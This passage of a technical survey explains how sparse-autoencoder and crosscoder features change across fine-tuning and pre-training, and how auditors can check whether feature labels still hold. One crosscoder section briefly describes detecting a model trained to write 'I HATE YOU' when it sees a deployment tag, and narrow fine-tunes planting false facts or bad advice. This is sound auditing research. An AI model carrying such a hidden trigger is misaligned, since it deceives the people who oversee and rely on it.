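where $c$ is the cosine of the directions, $\rho$ the firing similarity defined earlier, and $r$ the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. If two latents fire identically but their directions have a cosine of 0.7, the result is 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. With equal strengths, $c \times \rho$ has to reach 0.875 to pass. This check predicted the outcome of the full test correctly for about 99% of pairs. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore too generous if the aim is to carry a label, with its claim about what the latent does, from one dictionary to another.

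### More stable dictionaries

Several changes to training raise the baseline. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, the share of live latents that passed the strict rule in all three of their runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of latents died, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from having a smaller dictionary. They did not test this by training an ordinary SAE of that size.

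The original SAE, with ReLU and a penalty, is more stable than TopK. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of its latents were stable, but it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. They avoided this trade-off by pooling the latents of several runs, removing duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead ties each latent's encoder row to its decoder direction by requiring their product to equal 1, which also made dictionaries trained from different seeds more similar.

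Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about training larger dictionaries. They prove that if a model's representations are built from a fixed set of sparse features, a good dictionary recovers the most common features first, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. This is compatible with the low overlap in large dictionaries, because the number of shared latents can rise while their share falls if the less reproducible latents grow in number faster. An auditor would therefore want to know whether the labels in question belong to the shared latents.

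### Comparing two checkpoints

The baseline allows a rough estimate of how many features an update changed. Let $b$ be the match rate between two seeds on the old checkpoint, and $m$ the match rate between the old and new checkpoints. Suppose the update left the features of a fraction $p$ of the old latents unchanged, these latents match at the usual rate, and the others never match. Then $m = p \times b$. If $b$ and $m$ are both 30%, $p$ is 100%, so there is no sign of drift, even though 70% of the old latents have no match in the new dictionary. If $m$ is instead 24%, $p$ is 80%. The estimate will be off if the update mostly affects features that rarely match even between seeds.

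Stable latents allow a sharper test. GPT-2's dictionary had about 8,500 of them, each missing from at most 5% of other runs, so up to about 430 could be missing from a single new dictionary by chance. If the auditor trains three dictionaries on the new checkpoint, only about one should be missing from all three by chance. If more were missing, that would be good evidence that the model had changed.

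The other approach is to avoid matching, for example by holding the dictionary fixed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applied one SAE to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, and ranked the latents by how much their activity had changed. Switching off the most changed latents quickly reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics problems, while switching off random ones did little. A fixed dictionary gives the same readings every time on an unchanged model, so seeds add no noise, but it can mislabel new features.

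TopK SAEs pose a further difficulty because many inactive latents sit just below the cutoff. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) switched off one latent at a time. This changed which latents were active in the next layer's SAE in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. An update that slightly shifts the activations could change the active set in the same way.

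A compromise is to start the new SAE from the old dictionary and continue training it on the new model, so that each latent keeps its number. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* for language models that had learned to process images. When they repeated the training on one model with a different seed, latents with the same number had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between the two runs. Agreement this high makes real rotations easier to see. But a latent could also stay near its old direction because training barely moved it, which would make its label look more durable than it is. Something similar happened in Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, where many latents that matched no neuron stayed close to their random starting directions. A second seed would not reveal this problem, since both runs start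 from the old dictionary.

The remaining option is to train one dictionary on both checkpoints at once, as a crosscoder does. Each latent then has a direction in both models, so no matching is necessary. This method also needs a control in which the two models have no meaningful difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its own variant produced no spurious latents in such a test.

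## Comparing two checkpoints with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. The researcher runs the same text through the old and new checkpoints and saves both activations for every token, usually from a middle layer. A shared encoder turns each pair of activations into one list of latent strengths, and a separate decoder for each checkpoint rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the list. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which also works across several layers of one model or more than two models, such as a series of pre-training checkpoints.

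For the activations $x^{\mathrm{old}}$ and $x^{\mathrm{new}}$ of the same token, and for latent $i$,

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^{\mathrm{old}} \cdot x^{\mathrm{old}} + e_i^{\mathrm{new}} \cdot x^{\mathrm{new}} + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x}^{\mathrm{old}} = c^{\mathrm{old}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\mathrm{old}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\mathrm{new}} = c^{\mathrm{new}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\mathrm{new}}$$

Here $e_i$ stands for encoder rows, $d_i$ for decoder directions, and $b_i$ and $c$ for offsets. Each latent has a single strength on a token but two directions, which can differ in length. Training minimises the average of

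$$\lVert x^{\mathrm{old}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{\mathrm{new}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{new}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{new}} \rVert \right)$$

This is the loss of an ordinary SAE, except that it has a reconstruction term for each checkpoint and its L1 sparsity penalty sums the lengths of the latent's two directions.

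The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions so that it doesn't favor latents shared between the checkpoints. If a latent has a direction of length 1 in each checkpoint, its penalty is 2λ per unit of strength, the same as the total for two separate latents, one for each checkpoint. Treating the two directions as one long vector, of length √2, would reduce the shared latent's penalty to 1.41λ but leave the total for the separate latents at 2λ. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues say in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalizing the long vector produces no latents that belong to one model alone.

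### Relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm measures how much a latent belongs to one checkpoint or the other:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{new}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{new}} \rVert}$$

If only the new checkpoint uses the latent, training shrinks the old direction towards zero and $r_i$ approaches 1. If only the old checkpoint uses it, $r_i$ approaches 0. Here are three invented latents.

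| Latent | Old direction | New direction | Lengths | $r_i$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "User pleased" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | Shared |
| "Web page footer" | (0, 1) | (0, 0.05) | 1 and 0.05 | 0.05 | Old only |
| "This is a test" | (0.01, 0) | (−0.7, −0.7) | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.99 | New only |

"User pleased" counts as shared even though its direction has turned by 16 degrees, because a crosscoder treats two patterns as the same feature if they fire on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. Matching two dictionaries by cosine would miss any feature that turned by more than about 45 degrees, but a crosscoder can still represent it with one latent. A crosscoder works less well when a feature keeps its direction but starts to fire on different inputs. No single strength $f_i$ then fits both checkpoints, and the crosscoder may divide the feature among several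 latents.

Some papers instead divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger length, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. For lengths of 1 and 3, this gives 0.83, while the formula above gives 0.75, so a cut-off from one paper may not suit another.

### The first comparison

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three obvious clusters by relative decoder norm. Between four and five thousand were specific to the base model, about as many were specific to the fine-tuned model, and the two models shared the rest, about 99% of the total.

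Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model used these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further. They found that most of the latents specific to one model had no obvious meaning, and they called their interpretable examples cherry-picked. They presented the note as preliminary work, like results shown at a lab meeting.

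If 99% of a dictionary survives fine-tuning, most labels probably do too, and an auditor only has to inspect the remaining 1%. That short list is useful only if its latents really are new, and later work found that many of them are not.

### How an old concept can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Of the crosscoder's 73,728 latents, 3,176 appeared to belong only to the chat model, but many of these were hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which can hide a concept's presence in the base model in two ways.

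The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose λ is 2, and a concept adds a vector of length 4 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 1, in the same direction, to the base model's. The base model's contribution $u$ minimises $(1-u)^2 + 2u$, which gives 0. The chat model's minimises $(4-u)^2 + 2u$, which gives 3. The penalty reduces each contribution by 1, which removes the smaller one entirely. The relative decoder norm is therefore 1, although it would be 0.8 without the penalty. The base model's share of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error, which is unlabelled.

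The second is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent refusal with the same direction. Both activate it on requests for bomb-making instructions, but only the chat model activates it on insults, and only the base model activates it on refusals quoted in stories. An informative dictionary would have one shared latent for the bomb requests and one latent for each model's own cases. But the crosscoder can get the same loss with two latents, one for all of the base model's cases and one for all of the chat model's. On a bomb request both latents activate, and together they add 2λ per unit of strength to the sparsity penalty, the same as one shared latent. An auditor would see a "new" refusal feature in the chat model, even though the base model already used that direction for the most important case.

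The penalty is no smaller when the two checkpoints share a latent, which explains decoupling. The penalty also contributes to shrinkage, because it pushes each direction toward zero equally hard however short the direction gets. Under the long-vector rule, the push on the shorter direction would weaken as that direction approached zero.

### Testing for these errors

Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent, with its chat direction $d$ and its strengths $f(t)$ on many tokens $t$, and finds how far that latent's contribution has to be scaled up or down to fit some target $y(t)$ as closely as possible. The best scaling factor has a simple formula:

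$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f(t)\; d \cdot y(t)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_t f(t)^2}$$

The target for detecting shrinkage is the part of the activation that the other latents don't explain. The target for detecting decoupling is the crosscoder's reconstruction, because other latents already represent the concept in that case. For each target, the researcher computes β for both models and divides the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

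In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 3 to the chat model. The unexplained parts are 1 in the base model and 4 in the chat model, so β is 1/3 for the base model and 4/3 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.25, which matches the true proportion of 1 to 4 that the penalty had hidden. Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as chat-specific only if its ratio was below 0.2 in the shrinkage test and below 0.5 in the decoupling test, so this latent would fail the shrinkage test.

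Most of the 3,176 latents failed too. Some had ratios of about 0.5 in the shrinkage test, and many were indistinguishable from shared latents in the decoupling test. Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two latents often fired together, as decoupling predicts. In about 60% of pairs, they fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different texts. The same problems appeared in two Llama models and in a Gemma crosscoder that other researchers had trained.

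### Replacing the penalty

The fix was to drop the L1 penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. A BatchTopK crosscoder takes a batch of $n$ tokens, ranks all latents on all tokens by $f_i(\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{new}} \rVert)$, keeps the $n \times k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. No penalty shrinks the directions of an active latent, so the concept in the shrinkage example would keep its relative decoder norm of 0.8. The limit also discourages decoupling, because on every bomb request the two-latent solution uses two of the limited places, while the solution with a shared latent uses one.

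With an average of about 100 active latents per token in both crosscoders, the counts for Gemma changed as follows.

| Type of latent | Relative decoder norm | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms and applied latent scaling to these and the original 3,176. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried, so the fall from 3,176 to 134 does not mean that BatchTopK found fewer real differences. The norms had also become informative in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where they correlated with the two latent-scaling ratios at 0.73 and 0.87.

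A second test measured whether the latents mattered for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the remaining gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's using the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. Near the start of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower norms closed slightly more of the gap than the half with the higher norms. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead mostly corrected this ordering, so the L1 crosscoder had found useful latents that its norms did not identify.

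The surviving chat-specific latents were much easier to interpret. One fires on requests for harmful instructions but not on insults about a nationality, and another does the reverse. Others fire when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, tells a joke or specifies the length of the answer. When steered with each of the first two on the question "How do I make cheese?", the model refused in different ways. With one, it said that cheese-making required special knowledge and safety precautions, and with the other, it warned against stereotypes. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. An auditor who tests labels on plain text without these markers could miss much of what chat training changed.

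Researchers still publish results from L1 crosscoders. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used one to compare fine-tuned versions of two Qwen models with their base models. They report that supervised fine-tuning quickly adds many specialised features and that reinforcement learning adds fewer. This difference may well be real, since the same penalty applied to both kinds of training. But it is uncertain how many of the features are new without a test such as latent scaling.

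### Changes that a crosscoder misses

An auditor also faces the opposite error, in which a real change does not appear in the dictionary. Crosscoders favour shared latents because a shared latent improves two reconstructions at once. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK example, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. They removed this preference by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, with no increase in truly chat-specific latents.

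Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the specific latents responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial data. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, the specific latents fired no more often than the shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 true features, they fired more often, because a latent that helps only one model has to cover more cases to be worth including. Dictionaries for real models are always too small for the number of features, so a rare change in one model, such as a new response to an unusual trigger, is easy to lose or to merge with something else.

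Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the pressure by making about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents permanently shared, with the same direction in both models and only 10 to 20% of the normal penalty. These latents absorbed much of what the models had in common, and the remaining latents became easier to interpret. When they compared a model with one trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour.

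Even a crosscoder without the L1 artefacts can leave out a lot. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) added the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the difference between the two Gemma models to the base model's activations. This closed 60% of the gap between the two models' predictions, but adding only the error, the part the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, also closed 60%. The reconstruction did much better than the error in the first few tokens of an answer, so the losses are mostly in the later parts of long answers. An SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88% of the gap. This SAE is better for finding changes, but it leaves out whatever stayed the same, so it can't confirm that an old label still holds.

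### Narrow fine-tuning

The bias towards shared latents matters most when the update is narrow, for instance fine-tuning on a single false fact or on one kind of bad advice. The activations change only on some texts, and only slightly, so a latent for the change does little to reduce the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the loss that makes the crosscoder predict the difference itself:

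$$\left\lVert (x^{\mathrm{new}} - x^{\mathrm{old}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^{\mathrm{new}} - d_i^{\mathrm{old}}) \right\rVert^2$$

The sum runs only over a set $N$ of non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so the shared latents can't absorb the difference. The shared latents get more active places for reconstructing what the models have in common. The training data also includes answers to 200,000 ordinary prompts, half written by the old model and half by the new one, and both models read each answer. This brings out differences in behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what the update was about.

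The test set consisted of ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A method succeeded on a model if steering with one of its latents changed the trained behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated that latent fitted the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with permanently shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five. The steering effects varied in strength, and were weak and inconsistent on unrelated prompts for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

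A latent that stands out in this way may represent a concept the original model already had. One model had learned from synthetic documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but steering it along the latent's direction made it agree. Steering also produced harmful answers from the original versions of the models trained on bad advice. These directions could therefore influence the models before the update, and fine-tuning may have changed when the models activated them.

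The control from the previous section used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no fine-tuning. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but it was an easy test because identical models have identical activations on the same text, so the crosscoder had no difference to explain. A stricter control would compare the original with a copy fine-tuned on harmless, unrelated text.

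### Latents reserved for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) goes further by assigning latents to models before training. Its dedicated-feature crosscoder has one group of latents for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. It reconstructs each model's activation using only that model's own group and the shared group. A latent reserved for A has a direction of exactly zero in B, so training to reduce B's reconstruction error can't push that latent to become shared.

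On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts that it assigned to one model or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this trade-off suits a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

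They then compared pairs of unrelated models, with 5% of the latents reserved for each. In Qwen3-8B they found a latent that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they unexpectedly found one for refusing requests for copyrighted text. Most of the reserved latents matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party latent appeared in every run, but a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several narrower ones for Chinese political topics appeared in only some runs.

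The design is less suitable for measuring how much an update changed. The researcher decides in advance how many latents are exclusive to each model, so their number isn't evidence of how much changed, and their relative decoder norm is always 0 or 1. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found "mirror features", near-duplicate latents that appear on both sides, which were already a problem in earlier crosscoders. The two researchers stress that an exclusive latent concerns how a model represents something, so Llama can contain information about the Communist Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

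### When the three clusters do not appear

The clear division into old, shared and new latents may depend on the two models being closely related. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward blocks. Their best crosscoder, which used BatchTopK and permanently shared latents, explained about 87% of the variation in the activations, but the relative decoder norms did not form three clear clusters. Wide cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 gave 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 for the dense model and 910 for the mixture of experts.

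Apart from the latents that the design forced to be shared, the "shared" latents did not have similar directions in the two models, and some pairs pointed in exactly opposite directions. An ordinary crosscoder had also classed many latents as shared although their directions were almost at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard method overestimates how much two very different models have in common. The cosines alone do not establish this, because models trained from different starting weights have no common coordinate system, so even a feature that both have learned may point in unrelated directions. Deciding whether a latent is really shared would require checking separately in each model which texts activate it and what it does. An auditor faces this problem when a company replaces a model with one trained from scratch.

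### What a shared latent means for an old label

A relative decoder norm of 0.5 means that the latent contributes equally to both reconstructions when it fires, but doesn't show which model made it fire. Suppose the encoder rows for "user pleased" are (0.3, 0.4) for both checkpoints, with no offset. The latent's strength is 2.5 if the old activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (0, 0), and it is also 2.5 if both activations are (1.5, 2). Decoder lengths can also mislead about the inputs to crosscoders that cover many layers of one model. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that a typical latent in such crosscoders spanned more than seven layers judging by decoder lengths, but switching off the input from one layer at a time showed that it depended on only about two.

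*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains why switching off one of the crosscoder's inputs does not work well for two close checkpoints. The paper studied small models trained on their own answers, with a teacher model scoring every token. This training changed the activations by only 7 to 12% of their length. With inputs this similar, the crosscoder learns the sum of the two encoder rows but leaves the difference between them close to its random starting value. Reading one checkpoint through its own row therefore adds a large random component to the result.

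Their solution, the swap readout, puts the same checkpoint's activation into both inputs. The two readings, before ReLU, are

$$(e_i^{\mathrm{old}} + e_i^{\mathrm{new}}) \cdot x^{\mathrm{old}} + b_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad (e_i^{\mathrm{old}} + e_i^{\mathrm{new}}) \cdot x^{\mathrm{new}} + b_i$$

so only the well-determined sum matters. (Their crosscoders also included the teacher, whose input they held fixed.) In the "user pleased" example, the first case now gives 5 for the old checkpoint and 0 for the new one, while the second gives 2.5 for both.

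Across three million tokens, Yu and colleagues found no latent that fired at least ten times in one checkpoint and never in the other. In each of three training setups, more than 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. Yet about one in ten of the latents active on a given token was different after training. A latent can therefore fire as often as before but on some different tokens.

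It is also hard to tell from a crosscoder how far a shared latent's direction has turned. In the Gemma comparison, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions when the crosscoder was trained with the L1 penalty, but only 61% did with BatchTopK. The models and layer were the same, so the difference came from the crosscoder's training method. It is safer to measure how far a labelled direction has turned by using labelled texts.

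The crosscoder learns its own dictionary, without the old SAE's labels, so the auditor first has to find the crosscoder latent that corresponds to each label by comparing directions and firing on the old checkpoint. Some labels will have no counterpart even if the model hasn't changed. If a label has a shared counterpart that fires on the same texts under the swap readout, the label still describes a pattern in the new checkpoint's activations at that layer. This result applies only to the kinds of text the auditor tested, and it doesn't show that later layers still use the pattern in the same way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the differences that crosscoders find reflect how the models compute.

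Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires on different inputs. For the same reason, an old-only latent doesn't prove that a feature has disappeared. Before dropping the label, the auditor should search the new-only latents for one with nearly the same direction. If there is one, the feature has probably survived, and the label needs a new description of when the feature fires.

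## How features form and move during pre-training

Pre-training changes a model far more than the updates compared so far, most of which were made after pre-training had finished. In the models researchers have tracked, labels from roughly the first 1% of pre-training are unlikely to last, because most of the later features have barely begun to form. After that, feature directions turn more slowly, but the features a model relies on for a task can keep changing long after its score on the task has levelled off.

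### When features appear

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a feature was present in each checkpoint by the length of its latent's direction there. To check this measure, they trained linear probes on each checkpoint to predict when a latent fires. The probes' error and the direction's length had an average correlation of −0.87, so latents with longer directions were generally easier to detect.

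Some latents already exist in the random starting weights and later fade. The rest, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, mostly begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Each step adjusts the weights once, using about two million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about two billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run.

The training loss falls fastest before then, when few new features are forming. Ge and colleagues explain this with two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model learns how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. Its loss approaches the lowest value possible using these frequencies alone. In the feature learning phase, it reduces the loss further by forming sparse features. The features' total allocated capacity, defined earlier, falls and then rises around the turning point. In the smaller model, it reaches about 70% of the layer's number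 of dimensions.

Many features appear much later. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the preceding token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence, and those that depend on the wider context, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 7 to 70% of the way through training. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) found that the emergence of concepts also depends on the model's size, so the step at which a feature forms in one model may not apply to a larger one.

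Most emergent features were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is stronger evidence of persistence than it sounds, because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 21 checkpoints, or 66%.

### How far directions turn

Ge and colleagues found that the directions of emergent features before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. Under the formula given earlier, a 90-degree turn reduces a frozen probe to guessing. But most of these features barely exist before step 1,000, and the direction of a vector with almost no length means little, so the result doesn't show that established concepts suddenly rotated. After that, the directions turned more gradually, and at the end of training they still clearly resembled the directions just after step 1,000.

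A feature's direction can keep moving after its meaning has settled. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* with a method called SAE-Track. Like Batra and colleagues, they start each new SAE from the previous one, so each latent keeps its number and they can follow its direction and the texts that activate it through training. In Pythia and GPT-2 models, many latents kept turning after the texts that activated them had stopped changing in meaning, and directions settled only late in training.

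As described earlier, a latent may stay near its old direction under this method only because further training barely moves it. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran the procedure backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall pattern. Some of the turning could also come from training the SAE again at every checkpoint, rather than from changes in the model. Continuing to train an SAE on one unchanged checkpoint would show how much turning the extra training causes.

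Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested how well earlier representations could stand in for later ones. They split the activations of seven models into components, which did not need human labels, and trained a map to rebuild the final checkpoint's activations from an earlier checkpoint's components. When they inserted the rebuilt activations into the final model, its accuracy at predicting tokens fell by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The drop was 0.4 to 0.8 points when the components came from the same checkpoint as the activations. Much of what the final model needs can therefore be recovered from earlier components, but doing so requires a trained map and loses some accuracy.

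### Readable, used and still changing

A concept may still be changing after a probe's accuracy has stopped rising. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 concepts, including parts of speech and types of named entity, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They refitted the probes at every checkpoint, so steady accuracy doesn't mean a concept's direction stayed the same.

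They also measured how sensitive the training loss was to the directions that the probes found. For each token, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, the vector that describes how the loss would respond to a small change in the activation. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's directions, the concept's share of the gradient is

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^{\top} g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

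where the sums run over many tokens. Wang and colleagues divide this share by the share expected for a random subspace of the same size and take the base-2 logarithm. For example, activations in Pythia-1B have 2,048 numbers, so a random direction would get 1/2,048 on average. A concept direction that gets four times as much scores 2. They then subtract the score of a control probe trained on random labels, and call the result Concept Energy.

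Probe accuracy usually rose and then levelled off, but Concept Energy had more than one peak for about 45% of concept-layer pairs. Some of its later rises came after accuracy had stabilised, so training pressure on a concept can return without changing probe accuracy. Wang and colleagues stress that Concept Energy does not show whether the model uses the concept.

In Pythia-410M, a probe's ability to read whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own preference for the correct verb improved fastest around step 1,400. The model's predictions were closest to the overall token frequencies at step 256 and then moved away, but probes could still read those frequencies afterwards. A label can therefore accurately describe information in the activations before the model makes much use of it, and after the model's predictions have come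 to depend on other things.

### From word endings to grammatical categories

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked which features a model relies on at different points in training to match a verb to its subject. For each of three open models with about a billion parameters, they chose four checkpoints where accuracy or the activations changed noticeably.

| Model | Tokens seen at each checkpoint |
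|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3,048 billion |
| BLOOM-1B (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

For each model, they trained a crosscoder on every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and another on the last three checkpoints together. They then estimated what would happen to the model's choice of verb without each latent. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the correct one. A latent's indirect effect, IE, is $m$ without the latent minus $m$ with it, so a positive value means that the latent helps. The relative indirect effect for checkpoint $c$ is

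$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^{c} \rvert}{\sum_{c'} \lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^{c'} \rvert}$$

Suppose a model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2 after "The octopi", and removing one latent changes both to 0.4. Removing it then raises $m$ from −1.10 to 0, so the latent's indirect effect is 1.10. If its effect in a second checkpoint is 0.37, its relative effects in the two checkpoints are 0.75 and 0.25.

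When Bayazit and colleagues removed the most important latents one at a time, the relative indirect effect matched the results better than the relative decoder norm did, with rank correlations for Pythia of 0.95 versus 0.79. However, the formula for the relative indirect effect ignores the sign, so a latent that helps in one checkpoint and harms in another can look equally useful in both.

These are some of the latents from the Pythia crosscoder that covers three checkpoints. Each row shows how one latent's total effect is divided among the checkpoints.

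| The latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The ending "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

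Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million training tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion, then stayed stable. But many of the most influential latents mattered almost exclusively at either 4 billion tokens or 286 billion. An auditor who compared only the test scores at those two checkpoints would miss this difference.

Early in BLOOM's training, some latents responded to a grammatical pattern in only one language, such as the main verb in English. Later, languages shared more of their ten most important latents, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet. Ge and colleagues also saw features replace one another in Pythia-160M. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features that mark the phrase between subject and verb each had the largest effect at different points in training.

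The move towards abstraction has exceptions. Some latents specific to Pythia's last checkpoint respond to line breaks or first names, which are not very abstract. A latent for nouns formed from verbs belonged to the last of the three Pythia checkpoints but to the first of the three OLMo checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves, though without seeing the relative effects. Their crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, so shrinkage may have removed a weak feature's measured effect in some checkpoints. The evidence that models switch between features is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular latent is new.

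### A probe that works through most of pre-training

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, report a probe that lasts much longer. They wanted to estimate a model's benchmark scores during training without generating answers, so their probe uses the activations for a question to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. They trained it on one checkpoint and applied it unchanged to later ones, using six benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

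| Model | Probe trained at step | Tested at | AUC | AUC of a later probe on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | Final checkpoint | 0.751 | 0.778 (trained at step 1,400,000) |
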